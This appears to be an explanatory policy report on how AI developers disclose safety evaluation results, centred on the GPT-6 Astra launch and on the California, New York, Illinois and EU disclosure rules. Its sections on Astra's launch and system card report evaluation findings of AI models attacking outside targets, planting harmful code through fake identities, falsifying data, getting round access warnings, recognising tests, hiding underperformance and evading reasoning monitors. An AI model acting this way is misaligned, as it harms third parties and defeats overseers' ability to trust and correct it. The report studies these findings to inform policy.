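# Mandatory disclosure of AI safety evaluation results and its effect on how model launches are reported

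## How AI developers report capability and safety at a model launch

AI developers test a new model's capabilities and safety before they release it. A capability benchmark is a standard test of how well the model performs tasks such as mathematics, programming or operating a computer, and developers usually report the result as one score. A safety evaluation tests whether the model could cause or help cause serious harm, or whether its safeguards hold. Both kinds of test matter most for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, because nobody has much experience of how these models behave.

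Developers publish evaluation results mainly in the launch announcement and the system card. The announcement consists of the post, table and publicity that present the model. The system card, which some developers call a model card, is a longer document on tests, risks and safeguards. Announcements usually lead with capability scores, while most safety results appear only in the card. For years developers decided what to include in either. California's SB 53, the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, and newer state laws now require them to publish some safety results or report them to a regulator. Whether these requirements can make safety results as comparable and prominent as capability scores is an open question, and the answer depends partly on why the two are reported so differently at launch.

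### Why a capability score makes a good headline

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games and scores how efficiently it learns to play them, relative to people. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reported 99.9% for the new model, 7.8% for the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Readers can follow this comparison without knowing anything about the games, because there is one number per model, every model took a test of the same name, and higher is better.

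When a developer reports results on shared tests, readers can also see where its model trails competitors. In the same announcement, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra also came fourth of six on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. OpenAI did not lead with these results, but they are easy to find.

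Capability scores are harder to compare than they look. OpenAI disclosed in footnotes that it changed two settings for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 run and gave the model extra instructions on a coding benchmark. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, an article for the online publication Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out that developers often run the same benchmark in different versions or with different tools, and that several familiar benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Most safety results still fall short of even this modest reporting standard.

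One biology test shows how hard a safety result can be to summarize in a headline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. Experts' consensus answers score 80%, which OpenAI uses as a warning line. Astra scored 63.33%, below the line, but it had refused many of the questions. Counting each refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90.00%, above the line. OpenAI prefers the second figure because a refusal can hide knowledge. A high score suggests greater risk, but part of the rise came from the model refusing more often, which its safety training was meant to achieve.

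Even a cheating rate of zero can be hard to interpret. Astra never cheated in a test where its predecessor had cheated about half the time, and OpenAI treats this as progress. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, argues that a sudden drop to zero is a warning sign. He would find a fall of perhaps 50% to 75% encouraging, but thinks "almost never" suggests that the model can tell when it would get caught. Whether or not he is right about Astra, mathematics scores rarely prompt this kind of dispute.

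Some safety results can be reported as a simple, shared score that would make a good headline. Prompt injection is an attack that hides hostile instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and it can be measured by the attacker's success rate, where lower is better. Mowshowitz singles out this rate as a safety metric that works across developers, and he reads the published figures as putting Claude Fable 5.1 about an order of magnitude ahead of Astra. It may help that customers want this score, since a successful injection harms their own data, whereas the harm from a biological weapon falls mostly on people who never bought the product.

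### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. Its announcement opens by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". "Aligned" means, roughly, that the model does what its developers and users intend. The first paragraph also reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench (a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks).

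The introduction includes one safety figure, from a test OpenAI built after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026. The test measures how often a model given a very hard or impossible task attacks something outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the public product's safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%.

ExploitBench tests both capability and safety, so a perfect score is both an achievement and evidence of danger. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the document in which the company explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The announcement presents the 100% score at the top, among Astra's achievements, and discusses the rating at some length further down. Astra scored 39.0% on a version of the test with security flaws from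 June to August 2026, which it could not have seen in training. Some of those flaws may not allow a full attack, so 100% may be out of reach on that version. The 39.0% appears only in the closing tables. In the system card, OpenAI suggests that prior exposure may have inflated the perfect score, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that.

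A section on alignment and responsible deployment near the end of the announcement reports, among other things, that Astra never tried to get around Auto-Review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor that text for signs of misbehavior. In one plainly unfavorable paragraph, OpenAI concedes that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but gives no figure.

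The closing tables have 40 rows of scores. Thirty-four concern capability, if cybersecurity counts as capability, and 26 of those include at least one score for a model from Anthropic or Google. Six rows are listed under "Alignment", and only one of them includes a competitor's score. That row reports OpenAI's internal test of safe computer use, in which Astra caused unintended outcomes in 2.4% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 11.5%. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI could not know whether Astra was more aligned than Fable 5.1, because it had not run the tests that would show it. This result partly addresses his objection, but it is weak evidence for a claim about all the world's models, since OpenAI designed the test itself and notes that the companies' safeguards and computer tools differ.

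OpenAI also published a brief post on its user forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, which named eight capability benchmarks and repeated the phrase "most aligned" without a number to support it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page that makes seven points about the launch, is more candid about monitoring than the announcement. It says that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection under test conditions. It contains few figures and names no outside tester.

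News coverage drew on this material unevenly. The Next Web (2026) listed benchmark gains over the previous model and treated them as more concrete than OpenAI's talk of artificial general intelligence. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a television interviewer that Astra was the company's "most aligned model ever". The coverage did include one serious safety finding, the Critical rating, which is a single word with a fixed meaning and so about as easy to report as a benchmark score. Axios reported the rating and explained it in a sentence in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

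### What appeared only in the system card

The most striking results in the card came from outside organizations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs, it invented identities and made honest contributions to an open-source project so that its developers would later accept harmful code. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

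The institute's figure for the first condition is 12%, while the announcement gives 0% on much the same question. The two tests differ, and the institute could not tell how far the behavior would carry over to real work, because Astra could not reach any actual system and its reasoning often raised the possibility of a simulation. This weakens the institute's result, but the same doubt applies to the 0%.

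Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. That comparison would look good in a launch announcement, but Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

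Other results from the card had no figure, or no mention at all, in the announcement:

| Topic | Launch announcement | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No rating | "High", one level below Critical |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that try to defeat a model's refusals) | Stronger resistance, no figure | Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking prompts; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% |
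| Prompt injection | No mention | Gray Swan, an outside tester, estimated that attackers succeed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Warnings in the working environment, such as "access denied" | No mention | Astra tried to get round them in 19% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 64% |
| Control over its own written reasoning | Harder to monitor, no figure | Astra reshaped its reasoning on request in 60.9% of samples of about a thousand tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% |

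Three of these five rows are favorable to OpenAI, so a wish to bury bad results cannot fully explain why these results appeared only in the card. Many of the figures need a paragraph of explanation to be understood, and a launch announcement has little room for that.

On September 9, six days after launch, OpenAI also added a clarification to the card that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. This caveat applies directly to the 0% in the announcement's introduction, but OpenAI added it after the launch-day articles had run.

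### How long the cards are, and how much they differ

Astra's card is long but not unusual. In September 2026 Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words. The system cards average about 30,700 words, or some two hours of reading each, compared with about 21,600 for all 22 documents. Anthropic's are the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a later set of 28 models on the same publication's site, lists the Astra card at 28,000 words.

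Model cards can differ greatly in length between developers. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 147 pages, including 65 on alignment, while Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from April 2025, had six. These are extremes, and page count is a rough measure. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Astra card as a web page, which has grown since launch as the company added appendices on other products.

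Length is also a poor guide to what a card contains. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards consist largely of capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety evaluations or to the decision to release. The number of quantitative tests reported ranges from a handful to dozens. Two developers can each publish a long card but report few of the same tests.

The three writers' own solution was to summarize each model on something like a Pokémon card. Although the project was meant to help people assess safety evidence, its card for Astra opens with capability scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, presumably because those were the results that fit.

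### Promises to publish before the laws

Developers promised governments that they would report on safety before any law applied. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made a voluntary commitment to the White House to publish a report on each significant new model that was more powerful than the best then available, covering its safety evaluations and limitations. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to be open about how they applied them, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Neither text specified which tests to report, in what form, or how soon after release, or included a penalty.

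A 2025 release shows how much discretion developers had over when to publish a model card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published its six-page card on April 16, about three weeks later. Google had labeled the first release experimental, and on that view a card was not yet due. But people were already using the model, which was among the strongest in the world at the time.

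In June OpenAI released o3-pro without its own system card and referred readers to the card for o3, because the two share the same underlying model. But o3-pro uses more computation on each answer, which can raise scores on dangerous tasks as well as useful ones. OpenAI seems to have accepted this by August, when it ran separate biology tests on the "pro" version of GPT-5 because the ordinary version was already near the company's "High" threshold.

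Neither company admitted to breaking a promise, and each had an argument, since under a voluntary commitment the developer decided what counted as a release or a new model. Practice also varied among the other signatories of the Seoul text. Campsie and colleagues found that xAI, one of those signatories, had published no extensive card for any Grok model before Grok 4.6, released in August 2026.

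### The argument for mandatory disclosure

A legal duty could plainly fix the late and missing cards. Its supporters usually hope for more, namely that safety results will come to stand beside capability scores when people compare models. That hope rests on five premises:

1. The law gets safety results disclosed.
2. The disclosed results are comparable, meaning that a difference between two of them reflects the models and not the way they were tested.
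3. People who make decisions about models, such as buyers, investors, journalists and officials, notice the results.
4. Those people believe them.
5. Developers respond by testing more and by giving safety more prominence at launch.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, all five would be true only about a third of the time. But they are not independent. A comparable result is easier to notice, because a journalist can put it in a table, and easier to believe, because a rival has a motive to check it. The third and fourth premises are therefore more likely to be true if the second is.

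The Astra launch shows that the first premise can hold without the rest. OpenAI disclosed a great deal, including results that embarrassed it, and a patient reader could learn most of what this section reports from the card. But OpenAI mostly compared the model's safety with that of its own earlier models, and the outside findings did not appear on the front page. If a law only required every developer to publish a card of this kind, the same would be true across the industry. That would be a clear improvement where there had been no card, but it might not make safety findings more prominent.

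Mandatory disclosure can improve developers' conduct even if not all five premises hold. A regulator that receives results in confidence can act on them even if no journalist sees them, and a developer that has to sign its name to a result may test more carefully before anyone reads it. Either effect could make models safer without changing the launch announcement.

A skeptic could argue that developers publicize capability scores because customers want capable models and each company hopes to beat its competitors, not because of any law. If demand determines which results get prominence, mandatory disclosure may produce long documents and little else, except on risks customers already worry about, such as prompt injection. The counterargument is that buyers cannot choose the safer of two models without a common measure to compare them. On that view, the law would be most useful if it prescribed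 which results developers disclose, in what units, under what test conditions and where they appear.

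## California's duty to publish, and the New York and Illinois laws

California law now requires large developers to publish information about new models, which they had at most promised to do under the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that repeat most of its wording, so California's text largely determines what American developers have to publish about safety.

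AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, opens with the legislature's findings, including that "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required". The sections that follow make reporting mandatory but do much less to standardize it.

### Which models and developers the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by splitting the training into stages. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous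 calendar year.

Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a proxy for danger. A developer that found a more efficient way to train could build a more dangerous model below the limit and not have to report on it. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. The required review does not cover what the reports contain.

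The definition of catastrophic risk matters just as much, because it limits which safety results a large developer has to report. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

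- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Many of the safety results in a typical system card fall outside this definition. Prompt injection success rates, which come closest to a shared safety score that customers want, would usually fall outside it because most such attacks steal data or money on a far smaller scale. On a plain reading, the clause on cyberattacks also does not cover a model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge of the attack, however much damage follows. SB 53 does not clearly require developers to test for these things or publish what they find.

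### What a frontier AI framework must contain

Each large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Several concern the assessment of models: how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews both before deciding to deploy, and how it uses outside evaluators. Others cover its internal governance, its response to incidents, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer must also explain how it draws on recognized standards, when it updates the framework, and how it manages risks from using its models internally.

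Each developer chooses its own thresholds, which limits what a reader can learn from comparing two reports. Suppose one company sets its biological threshold at helping a novice make a known pathogen, and another sets it at helping an expert design a new one. Both could truthfully report that a model was below the threshold, but the first company's report would be much more reassuring.

Still, a framework under SB 53 has legal force, unlike the Seoul promises. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the act. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot drop a commitment without disclosing the change.

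The same rule gives developers a reason to promise little. If a company promised to run six named tests on every model and publish the scores, the state could penalize it for skipping one. A competitor that promised only "appropriate evaluations" would face almost no such risk.

### What a transparency report must contain

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an older one. This would make a delay like the three-week wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card hard to defend. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might argue that an "experimental" release falls under that exception, but the argument is weak if the public is already using the model for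 ordinary work.

SB 53 is less clear about when a variant such as o3-pro needs its own report, because it does not define a substantial modification. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it keeps much of its earlier discretion but must state its criteria in advance.

Every frontier developer's report must include seven basic items, none of which is a safety result: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Only a large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, the results of those assessments, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and other steps it took under its framework.

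| Under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model at deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries on internal use | No | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
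| Face the act's civil penalty for violations | No | Yes |

A well-funded startup could train a model as capable as any on the market and not have to publish safety results until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but revenue is a poor measure of how capable a company's models are.

The wording on outside evaluators is weak too. A developer must state the extent of the evaluators' involvement, which it could do by naming them. It must summarize their findings only if their work was part of the assessments under its framework.

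An earlier version of the bill may have required more disclosure. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, described the bill's transparency report as containing "specific details of safety tests and the rationale for releasing the model". The enacted law requires summaries and does not list a rationale for release among them.

### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

Beyond its general headings, SB 53 does not specify which results developers must disclose, in what units, under what test conditions or where. It does not name a test or set a minimum number of tests. Developers can report a result as a percentage, a rating or a sentence, without a margin of error or the number of attempts. A summary could reduce Apollo Research's finding that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs to "rarely falsified data", and a reader could not tell whether Apollo had run the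 task 10,000 times or ten.

Test conditions can change a result. On the biology test in Astra's system card, whether the model landed below or above OpenAI's warning line depended on how the company counted refusals. SB 53 has no rule on how to treat refusals, whether to switch safeguards off during a test, or how much effort to put into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and further training that bring out a model's full ability. A developer that puts less effort into elicitation is less likely to find a dangerous ability, so its summary will look better.

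SB 53 requires a developer to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. The act does not define those words, and they apply to the report as a whole, so a developer does not have to make an unfavorable result conspicuous within it. The act also expressly allows a developer to publish the required information as part of a larger document, "including a system card or model card". The summaries could therefore appear deep inside a 28,000-word card, and the launch announcement does not have to mention or link to them.

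California cannot easily fill these gaps by regulation, because the act gives no agency the power to prescribe what a transparency report contains. It does let the state's Office of Emergency Services write rules about which federal incident-reporting standards can substitute for California's. On industry best practices, the act only encourages developers to match or exceed them.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

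Developers may redact a published document where "necessary to protect" their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A developer writing a summary will seldom need to redact anything, because it can leave a detail out without having to explain the omission.

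The rule on false statements applies to all frontier developers, not only large ones. They may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

This rule applies beyond the transparency report, so it appears to cover launch announcements, interviews and social media posts. No other part of SB 53 comes as close to regulating launch announcements. If a company ran two tests of whether a model evades control and advertised only the favorable result, California could argue that the advertisement was misleading. The company could reply that both results were public and that it had good reason to trust the one it advertised. An announcement that did not discuss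 catastrophic risk would probably comply, so the rule may encourage companies to leave the subject out.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation was. Only the state Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would hurt a company's reputation, but the fine alone is unlikely to change how a major developer presents a model.

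### The shortest report that would arguably comply

It is possible to work out how little a large developer could publish. Here is a complete transparency report from an invented company:

> We released this model on March 2, 2026. Our website is the Acme AI home page, which has a contact form. The model supports English and Spanish and produces text. It is intended for general assistance and may not be used unlawfully. We assessed it for the catastrophic risks in our frontier AI framework, and it did not reach the threshold for any of them. No outside evaluators took part. We applied the safeguards that our framework requires and reviewed the assessments before release.

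The report has fewer than 80 words but contains an entry for every item on the statutory list. SB 53 sets no minimum length for a summary, and in ordinary speech "did not reach the threshold" is the result of an assessment.

The Attorney General would still have a decent case against Acme. "Did not reach the threshold" is arguably a conclusion drawn from the results rather than a summary of them. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the Legislature found that some developers' reporting is not sufficient to protect the public. If Acme promised in its framework to publish test scores, a report without them would violate the act however a court read "summaries".

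If the state won, Acme's report would probably be somewhat longer. Acme might have to name its tests and describe the outcomes in a paragraph or two. The act would not let a court order Acme to use the same tests as its competitors.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is the kind of document that SB 53 allows to serve as a transparency report, and it is more than 350 times as long as Acme's:

| What a large developer must summarize | Acme's report | Astra's system card |
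|---|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | One sentence | Separate tests on biological weapons, hacking and misbehavior by the model itself |
| Results | No threshold reached | "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical weapons, with scores |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | None | Findings from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Gray Swan, many with the number of runs |
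| Other steps under the framework | One sentence | Tests of safeguards, such as a 91.5% refusal rate on hacking prompts |

Most of the difference between these documents comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI could have left out the comparisons with its previous model, the number of runs in which Astra attacked outside targets, and Apollo's warning that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence, and still plausibly argued that it complied. Astra's card is therefore weak evidence of what SB 53 achieves, especially since OpenAI was publishing detailed cards before the law existed.

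Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes a similar point about the whole act, which it describes as largely codifying what major companies already claim to do, with the benefit of a level playing field. That seems right for the first premise, that the law gets safety results disclosed. The law most affects companies that would otherwise publish late or not at all. Even those companies may not disclose much detail. The first extensive card that Campsie and colleagues found for one of xAI's Grok models came eight months after SB 53 took effect. That does not show a violation, because the law may require only a brief card.

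### Confidential summaries on internal use

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and some models are never released. SB 53 does not require a transparency report for internal use, because the developer has not yet deployed the model. But internal use has its own risks. For example, a model that helps write the company's code may have access to the systems meant to monitor it.

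Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymized information about critical safety incidents, but the act does not require a public account of the internal-use summaries, even in aggregate.

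Confidentiality could make these summaries more candid than the public ones, because a developer can describe a weakness to the office without revealing it to attackers or competitors. The office could also compare several companies' results, which outsiders cannot do. But SB 53 sets no format for either the summaries or the public report, so the office may receive documents that are just as hard to compare. The office is also an emergency-management agency, and the act gives it no power to order a particular test.

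### Where "trust but verify" came from

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom turned to a group of experts for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. On July 9, 2025, Wiener announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was adding transparency requirements to SB 53, based on the report's "trust, but verify" approach.

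GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is implementing the law, explains the reasoning behind it. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that do not work, while delay leaves society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. It relies on the companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies claim. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the study, also co-led the group that wrote the 2025 report, so the study's account of the idea is authoritative but not independent.

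The open format looks deliberate, because specific tests written into law in September 2025 might have stayed there long after they stopped being useful. OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 10% to nearly perfect between one model and the next, and a safety test can become obsolete just as quickly.

Evidence is less useful to policymakers if they cannot compare it. SB 53 could have addressed this without naming any test, by requiring developers to state, for whichever tests they ran, how many attempts they made, whether safeguards were on, how they counted refusals and how uncertain the result was. These requirements would go out of date slowly and would reveal many of the differences that make it misleading to compare two results.

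SB 53 also relies more on trust than on verification. It protects employees who report serious dangers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it does not require audits or give any agency a general right to inspect the tests behind a published summary. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

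### How the New York and Illinois laws differ

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois together as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers offer their models in all of them. Unless federal law displaces these statutes, a developer can write one report for all three states, with a few additions:

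| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework from January 1, 2028 |
| Safety results that large developers publish | Summaries | Summaries | Summaries in a machine-readable format |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries, if not every three months | Developer decides, within reason | State office must agree | State agency must agree |
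| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Before it took effect, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced its text with one very close to California's. The version in the state's code, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical, but New York requires a framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail", a phrase California does not use. Both states require the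 same summaries of test results.

The more important difference is that New York can add to its requirements without a new law. The RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples, which are not exhaustive, include information after an incident and plans for sharing information, but not test results. A developer could argue that this lets the office consider new requirements but not impose them, though the office's general authority to make rules would be a fair answer. The RAISE Act therefore gives New York a plausible way to prescribe a common format, which California's act does not provide.

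EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that New York had opened registration for large developers and that the Attorney General had set up an enforcement unit. To register, a developer files a "disclosure statement" that covers its names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The contents listed in the statute do not include any information about how the developer's models performed on safety tests.

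The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to provide their summaries "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". A researcher could then collect the summaries with software instead of searching through long cards by hand, as Campsie and colleagues did with 22 of them. But the act does not define "machine-readable format" or specify any data fields, so two developers could publish files with no test, unit or threshold in common. Acme's 80-word report would be no more informative in a machine-readable format.

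The machine-readable requirement may still have some effect on system cards. Illinois, like California, lets a card serve as the transparency report, but that clause covers only the basic facts and the summaries, and the format requirement is in a separate paragraph. A developer that publishes a long card may therefore also have to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format. The easiest way might be a short separate file, which would at least let readers find the safety results without searching the card.

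The start date for developers in Illinois is less clear. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its section on transparency reports has no later start date. But large developers must summarize the assessments they made under their frameworks. Illinois does not require a framework, or the annual independent audit that goes with it, until January 1, 2028, so a developer could argue that it has nothing to summarize before then. Large developers already need a framework for California, so the gap may make little practical difference.

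## The EU's duty to report to a regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to account for their safety evaluations to a regulator, while the public may get only a summary. California's SB 53 takes nearly the opposite approach. The EU regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. "Provider" is the Act's term for a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

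### How the Act and the Code of Practice fit together

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these providers must document certain information for authorities and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content. The summary is the only one of these documents that the Commission describes as public, and it does not cover safety tests.

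Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The model's provider must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against attack, and "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". Article 55 does not name a protocol, so the evaluations may not produce comparable results. Annex XI, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, requires these providers to describe their evaluation strategies in detail, "including evaluation results".

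The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. A company that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. Article 55 allows this until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Such a standard could prescribe common test protocols, which would make evaluation results easier to compare than the Code's reporting rules do.

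### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluation results. That chapter applies only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk. Other companies may also sign it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so fewer companies owe the AI Office a safety report than have signed the code.

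Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list either. A non-signatory with a systemic-risk model still has all the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", a phrase the article does not define.

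A non-signatory can design its own report. Annex XI still requires it to keep evaluation results on file, but it has not promised to submit them by launch day or to include the details that the Code prescribes, so the AI Office may have to ask for results that a signatory would send unprompted. The Code still seems to be the standard for non-signatories. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, infers from the AI Office's first formal questions that it expects companies either to sign or to comply with the Code's three chapters another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

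### What a Model Report contains

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to write a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a systemic-risk model on the market. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out the report's contents.

Under Measure 7.1, the signatory must describe the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how the developer trained it, how people use it, and how its versions differ. The signatory must also explain how it intends the model to behave, including which topics the model should refuse, and supply the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything).

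Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins. It must also describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, how it decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. SB 53 requires no such justification.

Measure 7.3 requires signatories to provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and to describe how they conducted and scored each evaluation and how they elicited the model's abilities. They must compare the scores with human baselines, where these exist, and across the model's versions and across test settings. They must also estimate the risk both with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully elicited.

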